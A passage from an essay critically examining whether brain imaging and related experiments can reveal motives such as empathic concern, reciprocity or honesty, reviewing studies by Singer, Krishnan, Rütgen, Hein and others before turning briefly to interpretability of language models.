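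The expert would still have to infer a motive from the diagnosis. Suppose each man in the prison has committed one assault. Among the psychopathic men, 60 per cent attacked someone for gain and the rest acted out of anger or fear, while 40 per cent of the other men acted for gain. Before the scan, the probability that a given man acted for gain is 44 per cent. If his score falls below the line, and the brain measure is related to motive only through psychopathy, the probability rises to 45 per cent.

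Scanning more prisoners would not help much, because it would make the estimate of the average difference more precise but the two groups would overlap as much as before. A perfect test for psychopathy would help more. It would raise the probability that a psychopathic man acted for gain to 60 per cent, but there would still be a 40 per cent chance that he acted out of anger or fear, because a callous man can also hit someone when he is frightened. The court would learn more by finding out whether he planned the assault, whether he took anything, and whether the victim had threatened him.

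## Does sharing another's pain show concern for that person?

Sharing someone's pain and being concerned about that person can occur separately. A passer-by who feels sick at the sight of an injured cyclist may hurry away, while a paramedic who feels very little may work hard to save him. Researchers who study psychopathy often treat a weak response to other people's pain as a sign of not caring about them, which assumes that people who share someone's pain are also concerned about that person.

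### Four responses to suffering

Suppose a man sees a stranger shut her hand in a car door. If he feels something like her pain because she feels it, he is sharing her affect. *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors* cites a definition that also requires him to know that his feeling comes from her situation. Otherwise he has only caught the feeling, as a baby does when it cries because another baby is crying. If he imagines what the accident is like for her, he is taking her perspective. If her suffering upsets him and he is preoccupied with his own discomfort, he feels personal distress. If he wants her to be all right for her own sake, he has empathic concern.

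Of these four, only empathic concern is a motive by definition, and it is an altruistic one. Personal distress is a feeling that usually brings an egoistic motive, the desire to stop feeling distressed. Affect sharing and perspective-taking are not motives, though either can lead to one. A torturer can take his victim's perspective to work out what will hurt most. Weiß and colleagues describe shared emotion as leading either to compassion or to personal distress, so the same shared pain could lead one person to help for the victim's sake and another to help to relieve his own distress. Concern can also arise without affect sharing, as when a father who isn't frightened wants to comfort a daughter who is frightened of a harmless dog.

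Psychologists also use "empathic concern" for the warm, sympathetic feeling that Batson measured, and they ask people in questionnaires how often they have it. But having that feeling is not the same as wanting someone to be all right for her own sake, so a high score does not show that a person has an altruistic motive.

### From overlapping activity to shared feeling

In 2004 Tania Singer and colleagues looked for affect sharing in 16 women whose romantic partners sat beside the scanner. Electrodes on the couple's hands delivered painful or painless shocks. The woman could not see her partner's face, so she could not react to his expression. A symbol on a screen told her who would receive the shock and whether it would hurt.

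Singer's team found that part of the anterior cingulate cortex and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, became more active both when a woman was in pain and when she learned that her partner was. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* reports that only her own pain activated the somatosensory cortices, which register bodily sensations, and a more dorsal part of the cingulate. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires had stronger responses to their partners' pain. The team concluded that the women shared the unpleasantness of their partners' pain but not the physical sensation.

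Many later studies found a similar overlap. Fallon, Roberts and Stancak (2020), in *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, combined 39 studies of people observing pain, and describe the anterior insula and anterior cingulate as typically active during felt pain too. Some researchers drew strong conclusions from this. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* suggests that we simulate other people's pain, partly because single neurons in the cingulate respond to both felt and observed pain. Singer told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that people use the brain's representations of their own emotional experiences to understand what others feel.

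Inferring shared feeling from overlapping brain activity is a reverse inference, and it has the weakness Yarkoni found in inferring pain from activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate. The anterior insula is also one of the areas that imaging studies of every kind report most often. Learning that one's partner is about to get a painful shock is alarming and hard to ignore, as is a shock to one's own hand. The overlap might therefore reflect alarm or attention instead of pain.

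*Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that in people born unable to feel pain, the insula and cingulate still respond to scenes of other people in pain. They cannot be reproducing a pain they have never felt, so this activity can occur without shared pain. They also use additional prefrontal areas, so they may understand the scenes more intellectually than most people do. Their responses don't rule out that other people share the pain they see.

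### Are the patterns the same?

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing many neurons. Two experiences can activate the same region while producing different patterns across its voxels. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) compared these patterns in 28 people. In one session, the volunteers felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the forearm or foot. In the other, they looked at pictures of injuries to other people's hands and feet. They rated the pain after every trial.

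For felt pain, the team used a pattern from earlier research that tracks how much pain people report. For observed pain, they trained a new pattern and each time tested it on a volunteer whose scans they had left out of the training. The felt-pain pattern distinguished the strongest heat from the weakest in every volunteer, but it distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest in only 32 per cent, whereas guessing would give 50. The observed-pain pattern distinguished the injuries in every volunteer. It distinguished the levels of heat in 64 per cent, which was not significantly better than chance.

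Krishnan and colleagues then examined only the parts of the insula and cingulate that both experiences had activated. Patterns trained there on felt pain did not predict observed pain, or vice versa. This result is less informative than it seems, because even cingulate patterns trained on observed pain predicted it no better than chance (again, at 57 per cent). If the scans of that region contain almost no usable information about observed pain, a pattern trained on felt pain could not have predicted it either.

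The whole-brain results still show that the overlap in Singer's study is poor evidence of shared pain, but they are less convincing as evidence that people share no pain at all. The volunteers felt the heat but only saw the injuries, so the two patterns may differ partly because touch differs from sight. Excluding the visual areas at the back of the brain from the analysis made little difference, which partly addresses this concern. Krishnan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not design their method to be as sensitive as possible to what the two experiences have in common.

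The volunteers had to imagine that each injury was happening to them and rate how much it would hurt. The observed-pain pattern may therefore track how vividly people imagine being injured themselves. Someone could imagine this vividly without caring about the person in the picture.

Researchers from both sides of the dispute tried to reconcile their findings. Krishnan's co-author Tor Wager joined Singer, Keysers and Gazzola in writing a review, *The anatomy of suffering* (Zaki, Wager and colleagues, 2016). They propose that pain has specific components, such as a burning sensation in the hand, and general ones, such as negative emotion (Max Planck Society, *The anatomy of pain*, 2016). Empathy might share only some of these components. This proposal is sensible, but it weakens the original claim. If a person shares only the general negative emotion, bad news or a disgusting smell could produce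 the same feeling.

Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, made the conditions for felt and observed pain more alike. Their 65 participants received shocks to the hand or foot and believed that the experimenter was receiving the same shocks in the next room. The screen showed the same videos and symbols in both conditions. A classifier trained to tell pain from no pain when the participants received the shocks also did so better than chance when the experimenter seemed to receive them. It succeeded using activity in the right insula and on both sides of the mid-cingulate cortex.

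There may be some shared signal, but it seems weak. A classifier trained on shocks to the experimenter could not identify other shocks to the experimenter. The shared signal also may not represent pain. Two or three lightning bolts on the screen meant pain and one meant no pain, whoever received the shock, so the classifier might have detected alertness to the symbols.

Li and colleagues also suggest that group averages hide differences between people. Up to a quarter of people say they feel pain themselves when they see someone hurt. A classifier was worse at telling these people's own shocks from the experimenter's. They also say they catch other people's emotions more easily, but not necessarily that they are better at taking other people's perspectives. Sharing pain may therefore be common in some people and rare in others. But someone who confuses another person's pain with her own has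 even more reason to want relief for herself.

### Dulling one's own pain

Changing how much pain people feel can test the link between their own pain and their empathy more directly than a scan can. If empathy for pain depends on the processes that produce one's own pain, reducing that pain should also reduce the empathy. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, tested this on 102 people by giving some of them an inert pill described as a powerful painkiller. Those given the pill felt less pain from their own shocks, an effect called placebo analgesia. They also showed less empathy when another person received shocks, and less activity in brain areas related to empathy.

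Placebo analgesia works partly by releasing the body's own opioids, and the drug naltrexone blocks the receptors on which opioids act. In a second experiment, Rütgen and colleagues examined this mechanism by giving the fake painkiller to 50 people, then naltrexone to half of them and an inactive tablet to the others. The Conversation's *Why it hurts to see others suffer* explains that participants believed the second tablet would strengthen the painkiller, so they had no reason to expect more pain. Naltrexone blocked the placebo's effects on both their own pain and their empathy. Since both groups had the same expectations, a wish to please the experimenters cannot easily explain the difference between them.

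This is much better evidence than overlapping brain activity. A different method also gives it some support, since hypnosis that dulls people's own pain reduces their brain responses to other people's pain.

The participants may still have been judging the other person's pain by their own. Someone who finds a shock mild may assume that the other person does too, and so feel less sorry for her. Naltrexone would reverse this too, by making his own shocks hurt again. The participants knew that the other person had taken no painkiller and should have allowed for this, but people often judge others by themselves even when they know better. The experiments therefore show that people's own pain influences their empathy, but not that it does so because they share the other person's pain.

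Later results have been mixed. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave naltrexone without a fake painkiller to 35 people, who thought the pill would improve the scans. The researchers expected the drug to increase both pain and empathy, but participants found their own shocks less painful and another person's shocks less unpleasant to witness. Their estimates of the other person's pain did not fall significantly. This counts a little against the yardstick explanation, which implies that those estimates should fall too.

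Braunstein and colleagues argue that the drug acted specifically on the emotional part of empathy, since general dulling would have lowered all the ratings. But the estimates also fell slightly, and the study did not show that they fell less than the unpleasantness ratings. It is also hard to infer a mechanism from a drug that had the opposite effect to the one expected and did not significantly change how people tolerated cold water. Braunstein and colleagues add that all the placebo studies come from their own laboratory and have not been independently replicated, although another group found that the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) also reduced empathy.

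The same laboratory has not always replicated its finding that placebo painkillers reduce empathy. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022) gave a fake painkiller to 45 people and compared them with 45 others. It reduced their own pain, but it did not significantly reduce their ratings of another person's pain or of how unpleasant it was to witness. These ratings differed between the groups by at most 0.15 of a standard deviation, whereas earlier studies had found differences of 0.44 to 0.76. The effect of placebo painkillers on empathy may therefore be smaller than it first appeared, or may depend on unidentified details of the experiment.

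### Rats that avoid harming other rats

Experiments on animals can test the role of the cingulate more directly. In 2020 Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues, including Keysers and Gazzola, let rats press either of two levers for food. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, the researchers made that lever also shock a rat in the next compartment. On average, the rats then pressed it less, whether or not they knew their neighbour. The effect was stronger in rats that had been shocked before. Rats still pressed the harmful lever less when it gave twice as much food as the other, but not when it gave three times as much.

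The researchers then injected a drug that temporarily silenced the anterior cingulate. The rats became less inclined to avoid the harmful lever. They could still change their behaviour in a control task, so the drug had not simply left them unable to switch levers. This is causal evidence that the region contributes to avoiding harm to another animal, which neither Singer's scans nor Krishnan's could provide.

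The experiment does not show that the rats cared about their neighbours. A shocked rat squeals and jumps, and the rat at the lever may find this frightening or unpleasant. The paper's title, *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, allows for this explanation, since a negative reinforcer is anything an animal will act to stop or avoid, such as a loud noise. Silencing the cingulate could have reduced the rat's own distress, its concern for its neighbour, or both. The rats could not leave the box, so the experiment did not include the comparison Batson used to separate these motives.

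### Does the response predict helping?

In 2010 Grit Hein, Singer and colleagues studied helping directly. They scanned the brains of football fans while they watched a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. The fans could then help by taking some of the pain themselves, or they could decline and either watch the other man suffer or watch a football video.

The best predictors of helping a fellow supporter were activity in the anterior insula when the fan saw him in pain and the empathic concern that the fan reported. For a rival, the best predictors of refusing to help were activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, and a low opinion of him. Concluding from the accumbens activity that some fans enjoyed their rivals' pain would be another reverse inference. The predictions do not depend on such an inference, because insula activity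 can predict who will help even if nobody knows what it represents.

The football video gave the fans an easy escape, as Batson had given some of his students. They could have avoided the sight of suffering without accepting painful shocks, so relief from that sight is an unlikely explanation for their help. But fans may have helped out of loyalty to their team, or because they would have felt guilty about watching football while a fellow supporter was in pain. Activity in the insula could predict helping in all these cases.

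In 2015, Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues compared how well concern and distress predict helping. People could keep a sum of money or give some of it up to reduce the shocks another person would receive. They also reported on questionnaires how often they felt sympathy for others and how easily they became distressed. People who reported more sympathy gave up more money, but how easily people became distressed did not predict giving. If people had mainly been trying to relieve their own discomfort, we would expect the most easily distressed to have given up the most.

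However, the questionnaires measured general tendencies, not what people felt during the experiment. Someone who panics in emergencies may be calm about a stranger's shocks, so a low correlation with distress scores does not show that distress had no influence. People who describe themselves as sympathetic may also be especially keen to live up to that description.

The link between sympathy and giving was associated with activity in two parts of the reward system, the ventral tegmental area and the caudate, and in part of the anterior cingulate. FeldmanHall's team connected these areas with caregiving. An egoist could say instead that sympathetic people give because they enjoy it, a pleasure that economists call the "warm glow". Weiß and colleagues describe an experiment in which the reward system became active when people gave to charity, but less so when the experimenters made them give.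 But pleasure after helping does not show that pleasure was the goal. If a woman wants a stranger's pain to stop, she will probably be pleased when it does. She is also pleased when her team wins, but she doesn't support the team for the sake of that pleasure.

### Whose relief does the helper want?

Hartmann's placebo experiment comes closest to testing whether affect sharing causes helping. On each of 75 trials, participants could rest while another person received six shocks, or squeeze a handle to reduce the number by one to five. The other person was an actor who received no real shocks. Participants who had taken the fake painkiller helped less often than the others when they could prevent only one shock, but about as often when they could prevent more. They also squeezed very slightly less hard. When they could win money for themselves, the two groups squeezed about equally hard, so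 the pill probably hadn't reduced their effort in general.

People who found witnessing the shocks more unpleasant helped somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.22), whereas their estimates of the other person's pain had almost no relation to helping. In an exploratory analysis, unpleasantness explained the link between the strength of the placebo effect and helping. Hartmann and colleagues interpret this as a sign that affect sharing influences helping. The support is tentative because the pill did not change average unpleasantness ratings and the estimated effect was very small.

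Even a much stronger result would not show why participants helped. The unpleasantness rating measured the participant's own discomfort, and an egoist would expect that discomfort to predict helping. Participants who chose to rest also had to watch lightning symbols, which represented the shocks, appear one after another. If they found this upsetting, they could squeeze the handle to see fewer of them.

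Sharing another person's pain may lead a participant to help because he wants her to suffer less, or because the sharing makes him uncomfortable and he wants to feel better. A painkiller that reduced affect sharing would make him help less in either case, so the result would not show which motive he had. The same problem arises with silencing the rat's cingulate, and would arise even with a drug that reduced only affect sharing in humans.

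Making a sacrifice to help someone does not prove concern for that person, because people will also make sacrifices to relieve their own distress. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* (Orui, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of brain activity and bodily responses, and classified 37 of them as using "core altruistic" tasks. Most of these tasks required participants to give up money, often by donating to charity. The review's table mentions an easy way for participants to escape the situation in only one of the 45 studies, a 1989 study that measured heart rate.

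Researchers could separate the two sequences by intervening after people have begun to share the pain. For example, they could add Batson's easy escape to Hartmann's experiment by sometimes letting participants leave the room and do something pleasant while the other person received all six shocks. A pill that relieved distress might serve the same purpose. But if participants stopped helping after taking it, researchers would have to check that the pill hadn't also made them care less before concluding that they had been helping for their own relief.

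## Can brain data distinguish two motives for the same act?

Studies of helping usually start with an act and try to work back to the motive. In 2016 Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and colleagues started with the motive instead. They tried to induce one of two motives in each participant, had everyone make the same kind of choice in an fMRI scanner, and tested whether they could tell from the scans which motive they had induced. They reported that they could tell from the pattern of influence between brain regions, but not from the amount of activity in those regions. If they were right, researchers would have cases in which they know the motive in advance and can check a method against it, which they lacked in the debates about Batson's experiments.

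### Inducing empathy and reciprocity

The two motives were empathy and reciprocity. Hein's team defined reciprocity as the desire to repay perceived kindness with kindness. Each participant met two partners, who were working for the experimenters. The 18 people in the empathy group repeatedly watched one partner receive painful shocks. The 16 people in the reciprocity group repeatedly saw one partner give up money to save them from painful shocks. In both groups, the other partner did nothing to arouse either motive, so that the team could measure each participant's generosity without an induced motive.

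The team randomly assigned people to the groups and gave both groups the same number of painful shocks. Otherwise, a difference between the scans might only have shown that one group had suffered more.

In the scanner, participants then chose between two ways of dividing money with one of their partners. One option gave the participant more and the other gave the partner more. Hein's team called the second option altruistic, but "generous" is a safer word because people can choose it for many reasons.

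Both groups were more generous to the partner involved in the induction than to the other partner, and by similar amounts. In a statistical comparison, equal effects of the two inductions were more than five times as probable as different effects. The participants' feelings fitted the intended motives. In the empathy group, those who felt worse when they saw their partner in pain were later more generous to them (a correlation of −0.51 between mood and generosity). In the reciprocity group, those who felt better about their partner's decisions were more generous (0.57).

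### Modelling the connections

The team first looked for brain regions that were more active during generous choices in one group than in the other, but found none, even with a very lenient statistical threshold. In the two groups together, though, three regions were more active during these choices than during generous choices towards the other partner: the left anterior insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the left ventral striatum, which is part of the reward system.

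They then used dynamic causal modelling to estimate the effective connectivity between these regions, meaning how activity in one region influences activity in another. The method treats the regions as a small system in which each region's activity rises or falls depending on what reaches it. For the insula, a simplified version of the rule is:

change in insula activity = (strength of the connection from the cingulate × cingulate activity) + input from outside the system − natural decay

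Researchers have to estimate the strength of the connection because a scan doesn't show it directly. A computer program tries different values, predicts the blood-oxygen signal in each region, and keeps the values that best match the measured signals without making the model needlessly complicated. The result depends on which regions the researchers include. If they leave out a fourth region that drives both the insula and the striatum, the model may wrongly indicate that the insula drives the striatum.

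Hein's model had seven adjustable numbers. Three represented inputs from outside, one for each region. The other four represented connections between the cingulate and the insula in each direction, and from each of these to the striatum. The team estimated all seven for each person's generous choices towards each partner, then subtracted the values for the baseline partner. This left seven numbers per person that were supposed to reflect the induced motive.

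Finally, they gave these numbers to a support vector machine, a program that learns to sort cases into two groups. It treats each person as a point in seven-dimensional space and looks for the boundary separating the groups by the widest margin. The team tested the program on people whose data it had not used to set the boundary. They also tried the same program with other information about the participants.

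| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy | P-value | Approximate Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in generous choices | 41% | 0.93 | 0.7 |
| Activity in the three regions | 55.2% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Rise in generous choices and baseline generosity | 64.2% | 0.051 | 1.8 |
| All seven connections and inputs | 68.4% | 0.016 | 2.2 |
| The three connections with the most weight | 77% | 0.0007 | 3.3 |
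| All seven, plus their baseline values | 83% | 0.00004 | 4.9 |

If the classifier is equally accurate for both groups, an accuracy of 68.4 per cent gives a Bayes factor of about 2.2, close to Poldrack's figure for inferring language from activity in Broca's area. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that someone's generosity was motivated by reciprocity. If the classifier then puts her in the reciprocity group, that chance rises to only 35 per cent.

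The rise in generosity could not by itself identify which motive had been induced, but combined with baseline generosity it did so almost as well as the seven connections and inputs. The two inductions affected different people. Empathy made the less generous half of the participants more generous and had no clear effect on the rest, while reciprocity made the more generous half more generous and had no clear effect on the others. The two groups therefore behaved alike only on average, and an observer who knew each person's usual generosity could have made a fair guess at the motive without the scans. The fairest comparison for behaviour combined with baseline generosity is the connectivity classifier that also had baseline values, which reached 83 per cent. The scans apparently added some information beyond behaviour, but they were not distinguishing between people who had behaved identically.

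### What the classifier may have detected

The researchers did not observe anyone's motive, so they trained the classifier to predict the only label they had, which was the induction each person had gone through. A man in the empathy group might have given money because he felt sorry for his partner, because he felt guilty about coming off better, or because he guessed what the experimenters wanted. If some people did not acquire the intended motive, a perfect detector of motives would appear to make errors when scored against the inductions. A classifier could also get a perfect score by detecting some other effect of the inductions. Its accuracy could therefore understate or overstate how well it detects motives. A similar doubt can arise about objectives that researchers plant in language models.

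Memory is one such effect. When participants saw that they were about to divide money with their special partner, those in the reciprocity group could remember being spared pain, and those in the empathy group could remember watching someone suffer. These memories might produce different patterns of connectivity even in people who gave for the same reason, such as wanting to be fair.

The classifier may also have been detecting how much participants liked their partner. Participants in the reciprocity group liked the partner who had spared them more than the baseline partner. The classifier gave most weight to the connection from the insula to the striatum, and the estimated strength of this connection was higher in people who liked the reciprocity partner more (a correlation of 0.59 among 16 people). The empathy group showed no significant correlation of this kind. Liking someone who has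 been kind to you may be part of wanting to repay them, but we also like people for being funny, and someone who gave money to a funny partner might produce the same pattern without repaying anything. Researchers could test this by adding a group whose partner is likeable but has done the participants no favours.

The pattern for empathy is even less distinctive. The best-fitting model of generous choices in the empathy condition closely resembled the model for the baseline partner, and none of the connections they shared differed significantly in strength. Reciprocity differed from both, mainly in the connection from the insula to the striatum. The classifier may have detected reciprocity, or something that accompanies it, and labelled everyone else as empathic. Hein's team suggested that the empathy and baseline models were similar because empathy makes selfish people resemble people who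 are generous anyway. They found that empathy strengthened the connection from the cingulate to the insula in the less generous participants. However, these comparisons involved subgroups of only seven to nine people, and the key result was only just significant.

The sample as a whole was small too. If we treat the 34 predictions as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 68.4 per cent runs from about 52 to 82 per cent, and the interval for regional activity runs from about 39 to 71 per cent. The intervals overlap a great deal, and the difference in accuracy amounts to only four or five more people classified correctly. The study's claim that activity in these regions contains "no information about motives" is therefore too strong. A classifier can fail because it has too few people to learn from, and this one also used a summary measure of activity in each region, so it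 could have missed the finer patterns that Krishnan and colleagues used to distinguish felt from observed pain.

The 77 per cent figure may also be too high because of how Hein's team chose the connections. They ranked the seven numbers by the average weight the classifier gave them, then tested it with the top one, the top two, and so on, and accuracy was highest with three. The ranking seems to have used everyone's data, so each person probably helped to determine which connections the team kept, even though the classifier was supposed to treat that person as new. Choosing the best of seven results also favours a lucky one. The team could have avoided both problems by choosing the connections afresh for each test without the data of the person being tested, or by fixing the three connections and scanning new people. Neither problem affects the 68.4 per cent figure, which uses all seven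 numbers.

Despite these objections, a real difference between the groups' scans must come from the inductions, because participants were randomly assigned to groups and did the same task. If the classification holds up, what happened between two people beforehand affected the participant's brain activity during a later generous choice, and the pattern was similar enough across people for a program to learn it. This is better evidence than comparing people who happen to be empathic with people who happen to value reciprocity, since they would differ in many other ways. But the pattern may reflect either the motive or the memories and feelings that came with it.

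### Adding another motive

Hein's group has since studied what happens when a person has two motives at once. In *The neural computation of human prosocial choices in complex motivational states*, Saulin, Horn and colleagues (2022) gave each of 33 women four partners. Each woman had seen one partner in pain and been spared pain by another. Both were true of the third partner, and neither was true of the fourth. The team made the procedures for inducing the two motives more alike than in 2016. Every partner appeared in 24 trials, and where a partner did not decide whether to spare the participant, a computer did.

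The women chose generously in 67.7 per cent of trials with the neutral partner, 73.1 per cent after reciprocity, 77.0 per cent after empathy and 77.4 per cent after both. Empathy increased generosity significantly more than reciprocity did. Weiß and colleagues, who include Hein, nevertheless cite this experiment as showing that the two motives lead to a comparable frequency of generous choices. The gap was small, but if one motive produces more generosity than the other, a difference between scans may reflect how willing people are to give rather than why they give.

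Saulin's team also used a drift-diffusion model to infer how the women reached their decisions from their choices and response times. In this model, evidence for the two options builds up, with some random variation, until it reaches a boundary for one of them. A person with an initial bias starts closer to one boundary, and the evidence may build up quickly or slowly. When the women had both motives, they started closer to the generous option than when they had only reciprocity, but evidence did not build up significantly faster. Their initial bias was not clearly different from when they had only empathy. The simplest explanation is that the increase in bias came mostly from empathy. The team argued against this because the difference between empathy and reciprocity did not predict how much each woman's bias changed when the motives were combined, but a null result in 33 people is a weak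 reason to reject it.

In *Financial incentives facilitate the neural computation of prosocial decisions stronger in low empathic individuals*, Iotzov, Saulin and colleagues (2021) combined empathy with a plainly selfish motive. They analysed data from 31 women, each of whom watched two partners receive painful shocks and then chose how to divide points with each of them. With one partner, she would also get five euros if she chose generously in most trials. The researchers told her that this bonus would make up for whatever she lost by being generous, and they offered it in private so that she would not worry about looking greedy.

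Some evidence suggested that the procedure aroused concern and not just distress. Women who reacted more strongly to their partners' pain also scored higher on a questionnaire about empathic concern (a correlation of 0.36), but their reactions were almost unrelated to their questionnaire scores for personal distress. This evidence is modest because the questionnaires, like FeldmanHall's, measured general tendencies.

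Without the bonus, the women chose generously 74 per cent of the time. The bonus increased generous choices by an average of 24 per cent relative to that level. According to the drift-diffusion model, the bonus made evidence for the generous option build up faster but did not change the initial bias. It also had a larger effect on women who had reacted less strongly to their partners' pain. Hein concluded in a summary from the University of Würzburg that financial incentives work only in people who are already less empathic.

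That conclusion goes too far, because the most generous women had little room to become more generous. A woman who chooses generously in 90 per cent of trials can raise that rate by at most a ninth, whereas a woman who starts at 50 per cent can double hers. Some highly empathic women may have wanted the five euros just as much without it showing in their choices.

Inferring a motive from activity in one brain region is risky. In the less empathic women, the bonus increased activity in the anterior insula, which was also more active in women who reported stronger empathy. It is more likely that the insula responds to whatever makes an option important to a person, whether that is someone's pain or five euros, than that the money made these women care more about their partner.

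Iotzov's team did not find any region whose average activity differed between generous choices with and without the bonus, and concluded that both kinds of choice involved the same circuits. In a later review, Weiß and colleagues reanalysed the same scans with a more lenient threshold that did not correct for the large number of comparisons. They found more activity in the insula and cingulate without the bonus, and more at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes with the bonus. They took this as a sign that egoism and empathy use different networks. Since the data had not changed, it is safer to rely on the stricter analysis and treat the later differences as hypotheses to test on new participants.

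Neither follow-up estimated connections between brain regions or classified participants' motives, so they do not show whether the 2016 result can be repeated. Both studied only women and excluded participants who made unusually few generous choices.

### Resisting temptation or not feeling it

Similarly, two people may both turn down a chance to cheat, one because she overcomes the temptation and the other because she is not tempted. In 2009 Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton tested these explanations by paying people to predict the outcomes of coin flips. As a cover story for letting people cheat, they told participants that the study was about the paranormal ability to predict the future. In some trials, participants recorded their prediction beforehand. In others, they predicted privately and said afterwards whether they had been right.

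Nobody can predict coin flips reliably, so a person who claimed to be right far more than half the time had almost certainly lied. Greene and Paxton classed 14 of their 35 participants as dishonest, 14 as honest and 7 as unclear. When the honest participants admitted to a wrong prediction they could have lied about, they showed no more activity in prefrontal areas associated with self-control than when they lost with no chance to lie. The dishonest participants showed extra activity there, both when they claimed suspiciously many wins and when they admitted to losing. Greene and Paxton concluded that the honest participants were honest because they were not tempted.

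This result fits that conclusion, but it depends on finding no difference in a group of 14, so small that a modest effort of will could easily go undetected. Some honest participants may also not have thought of cheating. That would explain why they did not have to resist it, but not show that they would stay honest once the idea occurred to them. The design also could not identify individual lies, since even a cheat predicts about half the flips correctly by chance.

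In 2020 Sebastian Speer, Ale Smidts and Maarten Boksem solved this last problem with a different task. They showed 40 people pairs of pictures, told them each pair had three differences, and paid them for saying they had found all three. Some pairs had only one or two differences, so the researchers knew anyone who claimed to have found three in those pairs was cheating.

People who cheated more had stronger activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Those who cheated less had stronger activity in regions associated with thinking about oneself. Regions associated with self-control were more active when people who usually cheated answered honestly, and when people who were usually honest cheated. Speer's team concluded that people use self-control to depart from their usual behaviour.

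Together, the experiments give fairly good reason to doubt that honesty always takes an effort of will. They also show that researchers need to know a person's habits to interpret her brain activity, because the same activity can mean different things in different people. Their evidence about motives is weaker. A person may tell the truth without effort because she cares about honesty, because the reward is too small to interest her, or because she is afraid of being caught. Speer's team could be sure who had cheated on a given trial but had no comparably reliable way to tell why someone had been honest.

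### Knowledge and recklessness

Researchers can be more confident in their labels when the mental state is a belief. In many legal systems, knowingly carrying drugs is a more serious offence than carrying them recklessly, which means being aware of a substantial risk and ignoring it. In 2017 Iris Vilares and colleagues tested whether brain scans could distinguish knowledge from recklessness. They asked 40 people to imagine carrying a suitcase through a checkpoint, and varied both how likely it was to hold contraband and how likely the guards were to search it. In some trials participants were certain that the suitcase held contraband, while in others they knew only that it might.

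A classifier trained on the scans could distinguish knowledge from recklessness well above chance in the group that learned about the contraband first, but it failed in the group that first learned about the risk of a search. The order of the two facts changed the result even though the legal categories stayed the same, which is a reason for caution about using such methods in court.

The labels are good because the experimenters controlled what participants knew. A participant who reads that a suitcase definitely contains contraband will normally believe it, at least for the purposes of the game. The classifier may still have detected certainty in general rather than guilty knowledge, which researchers could check by making people certain or uncertain about something innocent, such as whether the suitcase contains a coat. Even if the classifier did detect guilty knowledge, that would not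 reveal a motive. Two smugglers may both know exactly what they are carrying, but one does it for money and the other because someone has threatened her son.

### Altruistic and strategic giving

Jo Cutler and Daniel Campbell-Meiklejohn looked for differences between motives in a 2019 meta-analysis of 36 fMRI studies of giving, with 1,150 participants in total. They called giving "strategic" when people could hope for some outside reward, such as a returned favour or a better reputation, and "altruistic" when they could not. Weiß and colleagues report that both kinds of giving involved areas related to reward, but that the anterior cingulate was more active in altruistic giving.

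This sample is far larger than Hein's, but its labels are less informative because they describe the giver's situation, not the motive. People who give anonymously may still do it to think well of themselves, and Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn counted such giving as altruistic. People who could gain from giving may do it out of affection. The scans may also differ because the two situations often involve different tasks. In a strategic game, a player usually has to predict what someone else will do.

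A smaller study by Weiland and colleagues, which Weiß and colleagues also discuss, had both weaknesses. It compared fair offers in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, with fair offers in the dictator game, where the other player cannot. The researchers assumed that people were strategic in the first game and empathic in the second. Fair offers in the dictator game were associated with more activity in the dorsal part of the anterior cingulate, which the team took as support for the empathy explanation. But activity in this region is poor evidence even of pain, and it cannot justify the assumption that dictators give out of empathy.

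In a later meta-analysis, Rhoads and colleagues sorted studies by the features of their tasks and found three clusters, which they labelled altruistic, cooperative and equity-based. Only the altruistic cluster involved both the dorsal anterior cingulate and the anterior insula. Grouping the tasks by program is better than dividing them by hand, but researchers still have to name the groups, and calling one "altruistic" does not show what the participants wanted.

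Even the people who compile such reviews find the categories hard to apply. Orui and colleagues define altruistic behaviour as having a definite cost to the person performing it. Yet their "core altruistic" tasks include two for which they could not clearly specify a cost. In one, participants judged whether facial expressions matched a social scene. In the other, they chose between pairs of words that stood for different values.

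A better way to separate strategic from other giving is to observe the same person with and without a strategic reason to give. RSM (2020), the business school of Erasmus University in Rotterdam, describes a study that did this with the ultimatum game, where the other player can punish a low offer by refusing it, and the dictator game, where the other player cannot. Some participants made generous offers in both games, while others did so only in the ultimatum game. A machine-learning analysis found that the two groups differed in how they used brain regions associated with understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. The researchers inferred that prosocial participants empathise spontaneously, whereas selfish ones empathise only when it benefits them.

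That explanation of how the two kinds of people think is another reverse inference, because those regions may be active when a player works out what offer the other will accept, without any feeling for him. It is still appealing, and it resembles the idea that people with psychopathy can empathise but seldom do so unprompted. The evidence about motives comes mainly from how people play the games. If a participant offers half the money to someone who can refuse it and almost nothing to someone who cannot, it is a good guess, even without brain data, that she made the fair offer to avoid a refusal.

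## Which lessons of brain research apply to artificial neural networks?

Someone who plays both the ultimatum game and the dictator game reveals part of her motive because the games have different rules. Researchers can vary a language model's circumstances far more freely. They can give it the same prompt a thousand times, record every activation, change a single number and start again from the same point. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a level of access and control that no biological system allows. Researchers in this field try to explain what a network does by the computations inside it.

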